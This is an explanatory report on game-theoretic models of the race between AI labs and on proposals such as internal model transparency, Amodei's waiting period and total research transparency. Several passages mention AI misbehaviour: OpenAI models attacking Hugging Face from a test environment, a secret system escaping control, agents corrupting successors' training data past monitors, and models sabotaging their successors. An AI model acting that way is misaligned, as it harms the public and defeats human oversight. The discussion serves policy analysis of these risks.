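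Foreign competition also limits how long a national rule can last. Axios quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The AI Futures Project thinks there is some room for a pause, because it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs halted. The table's row for a maximum delay of a year is therefore the most useful guide to what the United States could do alone. In that row, the rule cuts the probability of catastrophe by 28 percentage points, about two fifths of the reduction under the unlimited rule.

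### How much of the race comes from the prize?

A sharing rule would mainly reduce the reward for being ahead, so its effect depends on how much of the labs' speed comes from that reward. (Gan also finds that if every lab published its findings at once, the hazard externality would disappear too.)

If being early no longer helped a lab win the prize, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. Under the common rule, it would fall to 6%. By this measure, competition to be early accounts for 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91%.

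If the hazard externality is corrected first instead, each lab still competes for the prize but counts all of the danger that its own research adds. The hurdle drops to 2.75%, labs put 3.1% of their compute into research, and the probability of catastrophe is 33%. Ending the contest as well lowers that probability to 6%, which closes only 39% of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders, ending the contest closes 65% of the gap.

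The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. Better odds of the prize are worth 2.5% a month to a lab, and counting only a third of the danger makes that gain weigh three times as much, or 7.5%. Removing either force removes most of the hurdle, so the hurdle can't be divided cleanly between them. For policy, the 91% is the more relevant figure if a rule would weaken the contest and leave everything else alone.

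The answer also depends on how dangerous a full-speed takeoff would be. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe, which a common rule would reduce to about 4%. The hurdle under racing is then 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under the common rule. Ending the contest closes 69% of the gap if it is done first and 20% if it is done second, for an average of 44%. Even without any reward for being early, labs in this case would still put 5.2% of their compute into research, because they would see less reason to wait.

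If the risk from full-speed development is below about 12%, discounting and the hazard externality alone would push labs' research share above 50%. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk from AI at 5 to 10%. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so the figure comparable to the 12% threshold should be higher. But labs act on their own estimates of the risk. If executives think it is 5%, they would race even without a prize for being early, and a rule aimed at that prize would do little to slow them.

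### More labs, and one lab that holds back

Each additional lab gives the others one more rival to take the prize from and reduces the share of the danger that each lab takes into account. The racing hurdle rises from 5.0% a month with two labs to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. With four, the labs would use all the compute left after the fixed safety share.

These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given research share stays the same however many labs there are. If each new lab adds its own hazard instead, individual labs may do less research as more labs enter, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which go up to five labs.

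Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that splitting an industry among more firms makes it more dangerous, but for a different reason. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, so going faster means doing less safety work. When more firms divide the same total resources, the industry puts a larger share of them into speed. In Gan's model, by contrast, safety effort is fixed and the compute for research comes from customers.

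They also identify a critical market size above which firms race toward artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people), even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence closer, but it raises the risk on one side of the critical size and lowers it on the other. In some of their cases, mergers or the entry of a cautious public developer can improve welfare.

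The agreement between the two models gives some reason to think that the effect of extra labs doesn't depend on a single assumption. But both models assume that firms gain by being first, so their agreement isn't independent evidence about the real industry. If the models are right, a sharing rule that turned followers into serious contenders could make the race worse, even as it reduced what each lab gained from a lead.

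Gan's results are less encouraging for a company like Anthropic acting alone. If it cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06%, its two rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. This is 27% of the reduction that the same limit would bring if it applied to every lab. The rivals slow down slightly because they now compete mainly with each other, and a further head start is worth less to them. A lab that limits itself to 10% achieves a similar share, 30%, of the reduction from a common 10% limit.

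If one of three equal labs holds back, it might be expected to produce about a third of the benefit of all three doing so, and 27% is close to that. Rivals in the model do not speed up to take advantage. But the lab that holds back still improves their odds of winning the prize and lowers its own, while they share the added safety.

### How far can the numbers be trusted?

The 18 months, the 75% and the 50% research share are all assumptions. Gan took the first two from the AI Futures Project, which had offered them "for the sake of example" while explaining a proposal for risk limits. The 50% is close to the share of compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for research and training in 2025, but the model's takeoff period would begin later.

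Gan then chose κ so that racing labs would pick exactly 50%, so the model can't confirm that competition makes labs race at that speed. It shows how strongly the market would have to reward a lead for that speed to make sense. The required reward depends heavily on the assumed danger. A year's lead must multiply a lab's odds by 2.5 in the 75% case, but the same formula needs a multiple of only about 1.1 in the 25% case, even though customers behave the same way in both.

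Evidence on what a lead is worth could narrow the estimate of how much faster racing labs are. If customers move to a better model within months, as Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter suggests, a lead in sales may not last. A lead in automated research might last much longer. If the contest is half as decisive as Gan assumes, racing labs use 8% of their compute for research, take 29 months and face a 49% chance of catastrophe. Labs under the common rule still take 69 months, so racing labs would be a little over twice as fast instead of four times as fast.

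The labs in the model also earn nothing from customers while they develop AI. Real labs depend on sales, which could slow them down by drawing compute away from research or speed them up by rewarding better models. Gan's common rule is the best one for the labs' final payoff, which doesn't include what the public would gain from earlier medical advances or lose in a catastrophe.

The model also probably exaggerates the delay that safety requires, because it makes each lab keep the same research share from start to finish. A common rule therefore slows the early, safer stages along with the late, dangerous ones. The AI Futures Project criticizes fixed compute limits because most of the extra time comes when AI systems are still relatively weak. A rule that tightened near the end could improve safety more for each month of delay.

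In short takeoffs, where the full-speed period lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs settle on a 50% share. The same total danger is packed into less time, so each additional month at a given stage is riskier and delay adds less safety. Gan cites AI Futures Project forecasts with medians between 9 and 18 months, so a takeoff this short is realistic. With κ kept at 0.075 and a nine-month takeoff, labs race as fast as they can and finish in seven months, but removing the contest still closes about 91% of the gap.

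The argument for delay depends most on whether time makes AI safer. In Gan's model, safety knowledge grows every month, and half of that learning needs no dedicated compute. If safety knowledge did not grow, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs. Amodei argues in his essay that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because researchers could not learn much about alignment from such weak models, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

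### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of checks. Under the accord, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team make sure the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and give a committee of independent directors responsibility for the results.

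The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). On the same day, OpenAI presented new, more autonomous products, so the signing did not interrupt the competition.

The accord does not limit how fast a lab may develop its models. In Gan's model, the accord does not change the number of labs, the discount rate, the prize or the reward for being early, so the racing hurdle stays at 8.25%.

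Audits could still reduce the danger by getting labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. This reduction is slightly larger than one lab achieves by almost stopping its research. But the labs would also speed up, raising their research share from 50% to 75%, because a month's delay reduces the danger less once they know more about safety. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4%. Even the 54% is optimistic, because the accord does not require any particular amount of safety spending.

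The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and accepted that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law. Such a law would make the audits compulsory but leave each lab free to choose its speed. If the companies used their meetings to agree on a slower pace, they could face antitrust problems, which is one reason Amodei wants government support for coordination. The outside auditors may be the most useful part of the accord. The AI Futures Project would have auditors with extensive access inside the labs enforce its limits on research compute, and the accord at least commits the companies to working with auditors.

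## Is restraint harder when rivals cannot see each other's internal models?

Anthropic has offered to slow down if other labs do, an offer that Gan's model leaves out. The arrangement can work only if labs can tell whether their rivals are slowing down too, and rivals mostly see what a lab releases. During an internal stage like the six weeks of Claude Mythos Preview, a lab that had promised to slow down could work at full speed without its rivals knowing. A rival that suspects this has a reason to keep working at full speed as well.

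The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh examine this problem in two 2026 papers, one on how fast firms develop a dangerous technology and the other on when they stop.

### Keeping pace with safety

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or in society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can strike only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. The hazard rate, or chance of disaster per unit of time, stays the same or rises the further that firm is above the threshold. If both firms pause, the danger continues until the threshold catches up.

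A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. A racing firm gains capability faster than the threshold rises, by 1 − g per unit of time. What happens depends on the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold exactly as valuable as it is under the real, changing one. There are three cases:

- **Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race.** This is the extra profit growth that both firms get if they race together instead of keeping pace with safety. It outweighs the danger, so permanent pacing is not an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither firm gains by abandoning alone).
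- **Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.** Both firms would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- **Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.** This is the extra growth a firm gets from its own racing, whatever its rival does. The danger outweighs even that, so a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while against a rival that never will.

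In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which falls in the middle case. For firms that start level at the threshold, pacing is worth 0.400 per unit of initial profit and racing is worth 0.345. But a firm with a small lead gets only 0.340 if it slows down until a rival that always races catches up. Neither firm will slow down alone, although both would gain 16% by slowing down together.

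In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is ahead waits for the other to catch up, and then both advance capability only as fast as safety improves. But a leader far above the threshold keeps racing, because waiting would leave it in danger for too long. Restraint is therefore easier to start before capability gets far ahead of safety. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all favor pacing. The model includes only the firms' own losses, and firms that also cared about harm to the public would find restraint easier.

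### What a firm can do before anyone notices

In the analysis so far, each firm can always see the other's capability. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, between developing a model and deploying it. A rival learns of the model only when it is deployed, which is also when it starts to earn money and create danger.

Suppose both firms have agreed to keep pace with safety and one secretly starts racing. By the time the other sees the first result, the cheater has a lead of L × (1 − g), where L is the lag before that result is visible and g is the pace of safety as a fraction of full speed. The other firm can then race too, but it cannot go faster than full speed, so the lead is permanent. If safety advances at half of full speed, a six-week lag gives the cheater a lead worth three weeks of full-speed work, and a 15-week lag, as with the public release of a Mythos-level model, gives it a lead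 worth seven and a half.

Under the paper's formula, with the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9 beyond the threshold, keeping the agreement is worth 0.400. Breaking it is worth 0.345 if the rival responds immediately and 0.377 if the rival responds after a quarter of a unit of time. At a lag of about 0.61 units, breaking the agreement is worth as much as keeping it, and with any longer lag the agreement fails. These units do not translate into months for real labs, because the example assumes that a profit one unit of time away is worth only 5% as much as the same profit today.

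The lag matters only when the danger is moderate. If the danger is low enough, the firms won't hold back however open they are, and if it is high enough, they can hold back at any lag. Racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag in this version of the model, so even where openness makes restraint possible, the firms still have to expect it of each other.

The formula leaves out what an internal model does before its release. If that model speeds up research, the hidden lead keeps growing, and a firm gains more from cheating than the formula predicts. But secret development can also be dangerous right away, as when OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face from a test environment in July. That danger makes cheating less attractive to a firm that fears a disaster.

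Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through an embedded evaluator such as METR. For this to restrain a rival, the evaluator would have to report quickly how capable the internal models are. A report that covered only the models' safety, or that came out months later, would restrain rivals much less.

### Who stops first?

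At the World Economic Forum in January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) try to explain why in *Racing to Ruin*.

Here both firms develop at the same speed, and each chooses only when to stop permanently. The danger comes from developing the technology further, so it ends once both have stopped. Both firms then keep earning from what they have already built. If the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop as long as the other does too. A firm that stops alone loses ground to its rival and remains exposed to the danger the rival creates.

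If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, the race has a limit, which is the point where a firm would choose to stop even if its rival's technology never advanced again. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so neither goes further. If the news travels slowly, a firm that stops may wait so long for a response that racing forever becomes an equilibrium. With fast enough news, the firms always stop eventually, and although each would prefer to stop second, they pass the limit only by an amount comparable to the average delay.

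The result changes when each firm thinks that its rival might be of a type that never stops. Rational firms can then stop in two ways: together on an agreed date, or one after the other. The paper's example has a 10% discount rate and a hazard of 1, which means a 63% chance of disaster within a year if the unit of time is a year. Suppose each firm puts the odds that its rival is rational at only 9 to 100, a chance of about 8.3%. The paper's formulas then give these values, in years of current profit:

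| Average time to notice that a rival has stopped | Stop on the agreed date | Race on until the rival's stop shows | Stop first, with no agreed date | Both race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

If a firm needs four years to learn whether its rival has stopped, it does better to stop on the agreed date than to wait for proof, because waiting means years of extra danger. If it needs one year, waiting adds little enough danger to be the better choice. Both firms therefore wait, and the agreement collapses. Stopping first is also worse than continuing to race, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it needs three months, the agreement to stop on a set date still fails, but a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow soon, which is better than racing forever.

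As news gets faster, cooperation therefore breaks down once the delay drops below about 28 months, and becomes possible again only below about seven. Even with a three-month delay, the paper's bound allows up to a 56% chance that two rational firms never stop.

This reversal happens only in a narrow range of trust. In the example, each firm must think its rival is between about 7% and 12% likely to be rational. With more trust than that, at every speed of news above the paper's minimum, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop. The range looks implausibly low because disaster is so likely in the example that even a small chance of cooperation is worth trying. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, the same formulas give a range of about 34% to 42%, which is more plausible for labs that doubt each other's promises.

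Drawing on the paper, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues in *Import AI 468* that a slowdown would need both open information about AI development and tools to verify it, much as nuclear arms control did. The paper supports this but also implies that somewhat better verification could make things worse if trust is low. Fudenberg and Koh conclude in their August revision that faster detection alone may not solve the problem.

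Labs may also take longer to notice that a rival has stopped training than to notice that it has a new model. A release is public, but a lab that has stopped training releases nothing, as it would while preparing its next model. If labs keep new models internal for six weeks before release, rivals could remain unsure for much longer than that whether a lab has stopped.

Two assumptions limit how far the result applies to AI labs. It assumes that stopping is permanent, but OpenAI resumed its paused training run in August. If firms can restart, a stop proves less, though the threat to resume could also help restrain a rival. The result also assumes that danger disappears when development stops. Fudenberg and Koh find that if existing models remain dangerous, a high but steady risk does not restrain the firms at all. Only the prospect of rising risk does, and firms that already face great danger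 have less to lose by continuing.

### Can it be safer not to know?

An older model suggests that openness can be harmful even when firms trust each other to be rational. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. Another parameter, enmity, measures how bad a rival's success is for a team. At the maximum enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

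For two teams with maximum enmity and μ = 2, the probability of disaster is:

- zero if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own;
- 33% if each team knows only its own;
- 42% if each team knows both.

When both teams' capabilities are public, the stronger team cuts safety just enough to keep the other from trying to overtake it. It can be careful when it is far ahead, but takes a large risk to protect a small lead. Public information can still be safer than private information in this model. With enmity and μ both at 0.5, the risk is 67% if both capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

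Emery-Xu, Park and Trager trace much of the predicted harm from openness to the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they let luck affect the outcome. A small advantage then raises a team's chance of winning only slightly, so teams have less reason to cut corners to gain one. Knowing that a rival is close still encourages risk-taking, but knowing that the gap is large discourages it, and the second effect is stronger unless small leads are nearly decisive. They also find that risk is higher when the loser's safety choices affect the danger, however much the teams know. They warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

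The race among labs in 2026 may be much less decisive than Armstrong and colleagues assume. If Gan's assumption about how much a lead is worth holds, a lab three months ahead of one rival has only a 56% chance of winning, and openness would probably help. But if a small lead in automated research grows by itself, the race could become decisive, and the labs might be frightened to learn how close they are to each other.

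Luck explains only part of the disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh. Teams in the older model choose their safety once, after learning how capable their rivals are, so they can use that information only to decide how hard to compete. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms also learn what their rivals are doing and can respond, so they can slow down on condition that others do. The older model also assumes that teams give up safety for speed, whereas in the newer one safety advances on its own and slowing down gives it time to catch up. Real labs face both situations. News that a rival is only weeks behind could lead a lab to cut its testing short, but it could also reassure the lab that the rival is keeping an agreement.

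### Seeing a rival's model and using it

Seeing a rival's internal model lets a lab respond sooner, but it doesn't change how much the rival's lead is worth. If the lab can also use the model, the lead loses value. Neither of Fudenberg and Koh's papers covers shared use, but the first example above shows the difference. A firm that races alone adds 1.0 to its rate of profit growth, which is more than the hazard of 0.9. Observation deters this only because the other firm threatens to race too. If the other firm automatically got the same capability, racing would add only 0.5 and would not be worthwhile even if the other firm did nothing. With a hazard below 0.5, neither observation nor shared use would restrain the firms, because both would gain from racing.

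A rival that can use a lab's newest internal model can see how capable that model is, but still can't tell whether the lab is training a stronger one, how much compute it is spending on research, or whether it has stopped as promised. An evaluator inside the lab could report all of this, provided the lab did not hide the work.

If labs could only observe each other's internal models, they could also end up in the position that worried Armstrong and colleagues, where each knows that a rival is close and winning is still worth a great deal. If labs could also use each other's models, they would still know when a rival was close, but a narrow lead would be worth less.

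## Which sharing rules have been proposed?

A 2026 essay proposed internal model transparency, the most direct way to let labs use each other's models. Once a lab started using a model internally, it would also have to give researchers at other labs access to the model, but not to its weights. Other proposals would require the lab to make the model available to the public, delay its own use of it, or publish the research behind it.

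### Internal models for rival labs

Internal model transparency is meant to remove the advantage that a lab gets when one model helps to build the next. Suppose Google DeepMind's model is excellent at science but mediocre at coding, while Anthropic's is strong at coding. Anthropic can use its coding model to build a successor that beats DeepMind's at science. Under the rule, DeepMind could use Anthropic's model for the same purpose. If DeepMind also had better scientific data, which it would not have to share, it would end up with the better science model.

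A lab would then benefit from letting others pay for coding ability and spending its own money on things it can keep to itself. The author expects every lab to invest much less in frontier coding models, slowing progress without directly limiting its speed, but concedes that labs would still want such models for the revenue.

The rule is also meant to stop one company from getting far ahead, because its rivals could use every model it built. It would also let rivals' safety teams test internal models. The OpenAI model that led the July attack on Hugging Face was for research only, and the author thinks safety teams at Anthropic or DeepMind could have found problems in it that OpenAI missed.

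The rule could start with only American labs, since they are each other's main rivals, though Chinese labs would gain some ground. The author thinks China would probably join later, because sharing helps whoever is behind. A regulator would only have to check whether rivals were getting the model a lab's own staff used, not judge whether any model was safe. The author considers this much easier than monitoring data centers. But the regulator would first have to know which models the staff were using, and the author admits that checking any rule on internal use takes more technical skill than the US government has.

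The essay leaves some terms open, including which companies the rule would cover and how to stop them from serving weakened models or charging absurd prices. Its author expects the rule to speed up AI progress in the short term, because labs that had fallen behind could compete again.

### Internal models for everyone

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, has proposed giving the public access to any model that a lab's employees can use. Under this equal-access rule, a lab could not let its staff use a model that it was not ready to release. The rule would need an exception for testers, since a lab has to test a model before deciding whether to release it.

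The idea of equal access goes back to Kokotajlo's April 2025 essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. Kokotajlo thought a lab might well build artificial general intelligence within a few years and would probably keep it secret at first. Few people would then be able to notice if the system was escaping control, and those who commanded it could gain great power over everyone else. Equal access addresses both dangers by giving outsiders what insiders have. It would also affect the race between labs, because rival labs would get the same access as the rest of the public.

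Equal access carries a risk of misuse that sharing among labs mostly avoids. When Anthropic's staff got Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, the companies whose software it could attack had not yet had a chance to fix the flaws. Under an equal access rule, Anthropic would have had to release the model that day or keep it from most of its staff until the public could have it. Anthropic had a filtered model at that level of capability ready for the public in June. If a filtered version did not count as equal access, a lab could never keep the full version for itself.

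### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei would restrict how labs use their new models without making them share those models with rivals. His November essay outlines a federal law for companies at or near the frontier, based on five principles:

1. A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, test the models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk to the public.
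3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. Beyond certain capability thresholds, a company may train or deploy a model only if safety and security have improved to match.

States could go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees and would let federal law override state law on frontier AI only in the narrow areas the federal law covers.

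The fourth principle, a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, is the new one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, believes Amodei is the only head of a frontier lab to have called for such a limit. Amodei sees recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, labs have for years used AI for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, a model would build its successor without human involvement or understanding, and the successor would do the same. He thinks this could soon be possible and that no company should do it.

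A waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, would separate the two, and a government agency could make it much longer. Gould and Bostock quote him calling it "a control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

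During the wait, a lab could sell the model or keep it in house. Selling would be more attractive than it is now, because the lab could not yet use the model to get ahead in capabilities research. The six weeks when only Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview would have fit within even the shortest wait Amodei suggests. But a lab that feared distillation, or had not finished its safeguards, could still hold the model back.

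The first replies mostly supported the wait and asked for more. Gould and Bostock calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, far less than the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland also wants a longer wait. He supports the first three principles and thinks the government should be able to block dangerous models, though he expects its decisions to be contested. He objects to the fifth principle and would limit the compute that labs spend on research instead of tying each step to a judgment about safety. He thinks getting the risk very low would take many years. That is much longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement will probably be necessary.

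### Ninety days in public first

Two days after Amodei's essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposed an amendment in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that would turn the wait into a sharing rule. A lab would have to give the public access to a model for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. He expects the rule to help researchers improve alignment by trial and error, alert people and governments to what AI can do, keep the leading company from amassing too much power, and weaken the race.

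The condition would not force a lab to release every model. A lab could take as long as it needed to make a model honest and build safeguards against misuse, but the 90 days would begin only once the model was public. The lab could also block the public version from doing frontier machine-learning research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to get ahead while American labs waited. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for its own AI research only if the filtered version, Fable, had also been available to the public.

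Some people in the industry think the best internal models are too dangerous to release. Patel replies that such models are even less fit to build their successors. He thinks a lab must do all the work of making a model safe for the public, and more, before trusting it with AI research. He argues that if a lab's monitors cannot catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, they cannot be trusted to catch many AI agents corrupting the next model's training data.

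This argument is strong for models that labs cannot control, like those that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI described in November, but weaker when the only problem is misuse. A model that faithfully followed every instruction could be very dangerous in the hands of a terrorist and fairly safe among researchers who never ask it for weapons. A lab might reasonably use such a model internally while it was still building filters for the public, but Patel's rule would make it wait. Patel would accept that delay, since he thinks humanity benefits when preparing a release slows down recursive self-improvement.

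He also argues that labs will release less and less unless they are required to. Preparing a release takes legal work, safeguards and extra training in skills such as designing slides, which do nothing for AI research. The public may also turn against new models. Patel thinks AI is probably only a year or two from automating some white-collar jobs from start to finish, and labs might avoid a backlash by keeping such models internal. The money from selling current models will also seem small compared with what a lab could earn by reaching superintelligence first.

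In a passage reproduced in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), he cites as evidence a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic itself now accounts for about a third of all Claude use, up from below 10% between January and June. By its estimate, training, experiments and this internal use together take over 70% of Anthropic's compute. If these figures are right, Anthropic's priorities have shifted quickly. But they don't show that it could do without customers, whose payments it needs to meet its compute commitments.

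AdamYedidia found the essay very convincing and became noticeably more favorable to releasing the powerful models expected in 2027, though he would rather stop frontier progress altogether. But he doubts that a public trial without incidents would prove much about whether a model is safe to use for building its successor. His doubt seems justified, because a model that would sabotage its successor has no opportunity to do so while helping customers with tasks like spreadsheets. If the public version refused machine-learning research, users would not even see how the model behaved on the work that matters most.

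That refusal also limits how much the condition could do about the race. Rivals could distill the public model and would know roughly how good it was, but they would not get the research tool that internal model transparency would give them. The lab's research lead would shrink mainly because the lab had to wait.

In 2026, 15 weeks passed between Anthropic's staff getting Mythos Preview and the public getting a model of that level. Adding 90 days would make the wait 195 days, more than twice the upper end of Amodei's range. In Gould and Bostock's results, each extra day of waiting between 14 and 60 days delays superintelligence by about two days. If that held for much longer waits, which is a big assumption, a 195-day wait would delay superintelligence by a little over a year. The condition might therefore give Amodei the time he wants, mostly because of the months a lab spends preparing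 its release.

### Publishing the research itself

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's long-term plan, proposes much more sharing. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China agree to develop AI slowly and check each other's compliance. The project recommends combining this with total research transparency, which would make nearly all frontier algorithms, code and experiments public at once. Model weights and much of the training data would stay secret.

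Companies would keep two kinds of data centers, one to run approved models for customers and one for training, experiments and any AI models that do AI research. Anyone could buy computing time in the research centers and experiment on unfinished models with the same access as a lab's own researchers. The plan therefore opens up models as well as findings, though only inside the research centers.

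To protect the weights, the plan limits the data leaving a research center to about one megabyte per second. Users would bid for this capacity, and a public database would keep a copy of everything they took out. Transferring a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, would take almost 12 days even with all of the capacity, while a description of a new algorithm would take moments.

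The project mainly aims to help governments and companies make better decisions. Officials now get most of their expert advice on the newest models from employees of the companies they are trying to regulate. If the evidence were public, anyone could look for mistakes in a lab's argument that its model was safe. The project also aims to make it harder to abuse power, for example by secretly training a model to be loyal to its maker.

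Total research transparency would also weaken the race between labs. Many researchers value being able to read a model's reasoning in ordinary language, but each lab has a reason to explore designs that would make the reasoning unreadable if they might also make the model more capable. With total transparency, competitors would get any such design immediately, so the lab would gain no lead by making its model harder to monitor.

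The project compares four arrangements and estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders under the first three:

- Total research transparency would leak about 67%. The figure is below 100% because some progress comes from better training data, much of which would stay secret.
- Filtered transparency would leak about 47%. Researchers would work inside a guarded site that American and Chinese auditors could inspect, and the public might see edited reports. But researchers could go home, taking what they had learned with them.
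- Algorithmic security would leak about 14%. Researchers and auditors would have to stay on the site and could not send out any information.
- A shutdown would ban AI research that needs a lot of compute, so there would be no new algorithms to leak.

The project calls these estimates very rough and notes that its members are not security experts. If the estimates are about right, filtering reduces leakage by only 20 percentage points compared with publishing almost everything. The project accepts the extra leakage because its members worry more about bad regulation than about secret AI projects. Someone more worried about secret projects would probably prefer algorithmic security.

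Publishing everything could also discourage some safety research, since a lab could not hide results that made its model look bad. The project expects opposition from leading labs and from much of the US executive branch. Internal model transparency has been proposed as a more practical substitute, because labs would share only the finished model and American regulators could start without a treaty.

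### Access only for people who check the models

Access parity, a narrower proposal, would give outside safety researchers a new model at the same time as a lab's own staff, but would not give it to rivals or the public. Only a small fraction of people qualified to do alignment research can now use the newest models and see the latest evidence about them. The person who proposed internal model transparency would consider adding METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, to the list of recipients. The two groups led the investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

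Access parity for researchers would not strengthen a lab's competitors, so labs would have less reason to resist it than a rule that did, but it would also do little to reduce competition between them. The evaluators in Amodei's third principle are similar, except that their job is to check a lab's safeguards, while researchers with access parity could choose their own questions.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has suggested that rival labs examine each other's models before release. Rivals have the skills for this and a reason to report a competitor's carelessness. They also have a reason to exaggerate it, because a delay would help them sell their own models. The examination would come just before release, so a lab could use its model internally for months beforehand.

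### What has entered a bill?

By early December 2026, no bill had included a rule that would give rivals or the public a lab's internal models or research. Internal model transparency and Patel's condition have been proposed only in essays, and total research transparency is part of a think tank's plan. The equal-access rule and Musk's idea have advanced no further. Amodei's waiting period is part of what he calls an early outline of possible legislation.

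Lawmakers have made more progress on measures that don't require labs to give competitors anything. California already requires some of the risk reporting in his first principle, and state legislators have proposed mandatory outside audits.

| Proposal | What triggers it | What outsiders get | Who gets it | When | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal model transparency | Internal use of a model | Model access | Researchers at rival labs, perhaps trusted evaluators | As soon as internal use starts | Make automated AI research less of an advantage |
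| Kokotajlo's equal-access rule | Employees' use of a model | Model access | The public | As soon as employees have it | Prevent secret development and concentrated power |
| Amodei's waiting period | Training of a significantly more capable model | Nothing | Nobody | The lab waits 60 to 90 days before research use | Keep recursive self-improvement under control |
| Patel's public-deployment condition | Plan to use a model to build its successor | Model access, with safeguards | The public | At least 90 days before that use | Expose problems early and keep the internal-external gap small |
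| Total research transparency | Any frontier research | Algorithms, code and experiments, but no weights | The public | Almost immediately | Improve public oversight and regulation |
| Access parity | Internal use of a model | Model access | Outside safety researchers | When employees get it | Find safety problems |
| Musk's examination by rivals | Planned release | A chance to test the model | Rival labs | Before release | Catch dangerous models |

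## Would sharing make labs invest less?

Supporters of internal model transparency and of total research transparency expect labs to spend less on advances they have to share. Economists have studied this effect since the 1960s, usually as a problem, because they wanted firms to do more research. Supporters of these two proposals want spending to drop, but the drop would slow AI development only if labs did not make up for it by using each other's results.

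### Letting a rival pay for the coding model

The free-riding argument for internal model transparency starts with a science lab that could use a coding lab's model without handing over its own data. The science lab would do best to let the coding lab pay for the shared tool. The coding lab can anticipate this, so it also has less reason to build the tool.

In a hypothetical example, a much better coding model costs $4 billion to develop and is worth $2 billion to any lab that can use it for research. If only one of two labs can use it, that lab also takes $3 billion of business from the other.

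Without sharing, a lab that builds the model alone gains $1 billion and its rival loses $3 billion. If both build it, each loses $2 billion. Building is the better choice whatever the other lab does, so both build it and lose money. With sharing, a lab that builds the model loses $2 billion whatever its rival does, so neither lab builds it.

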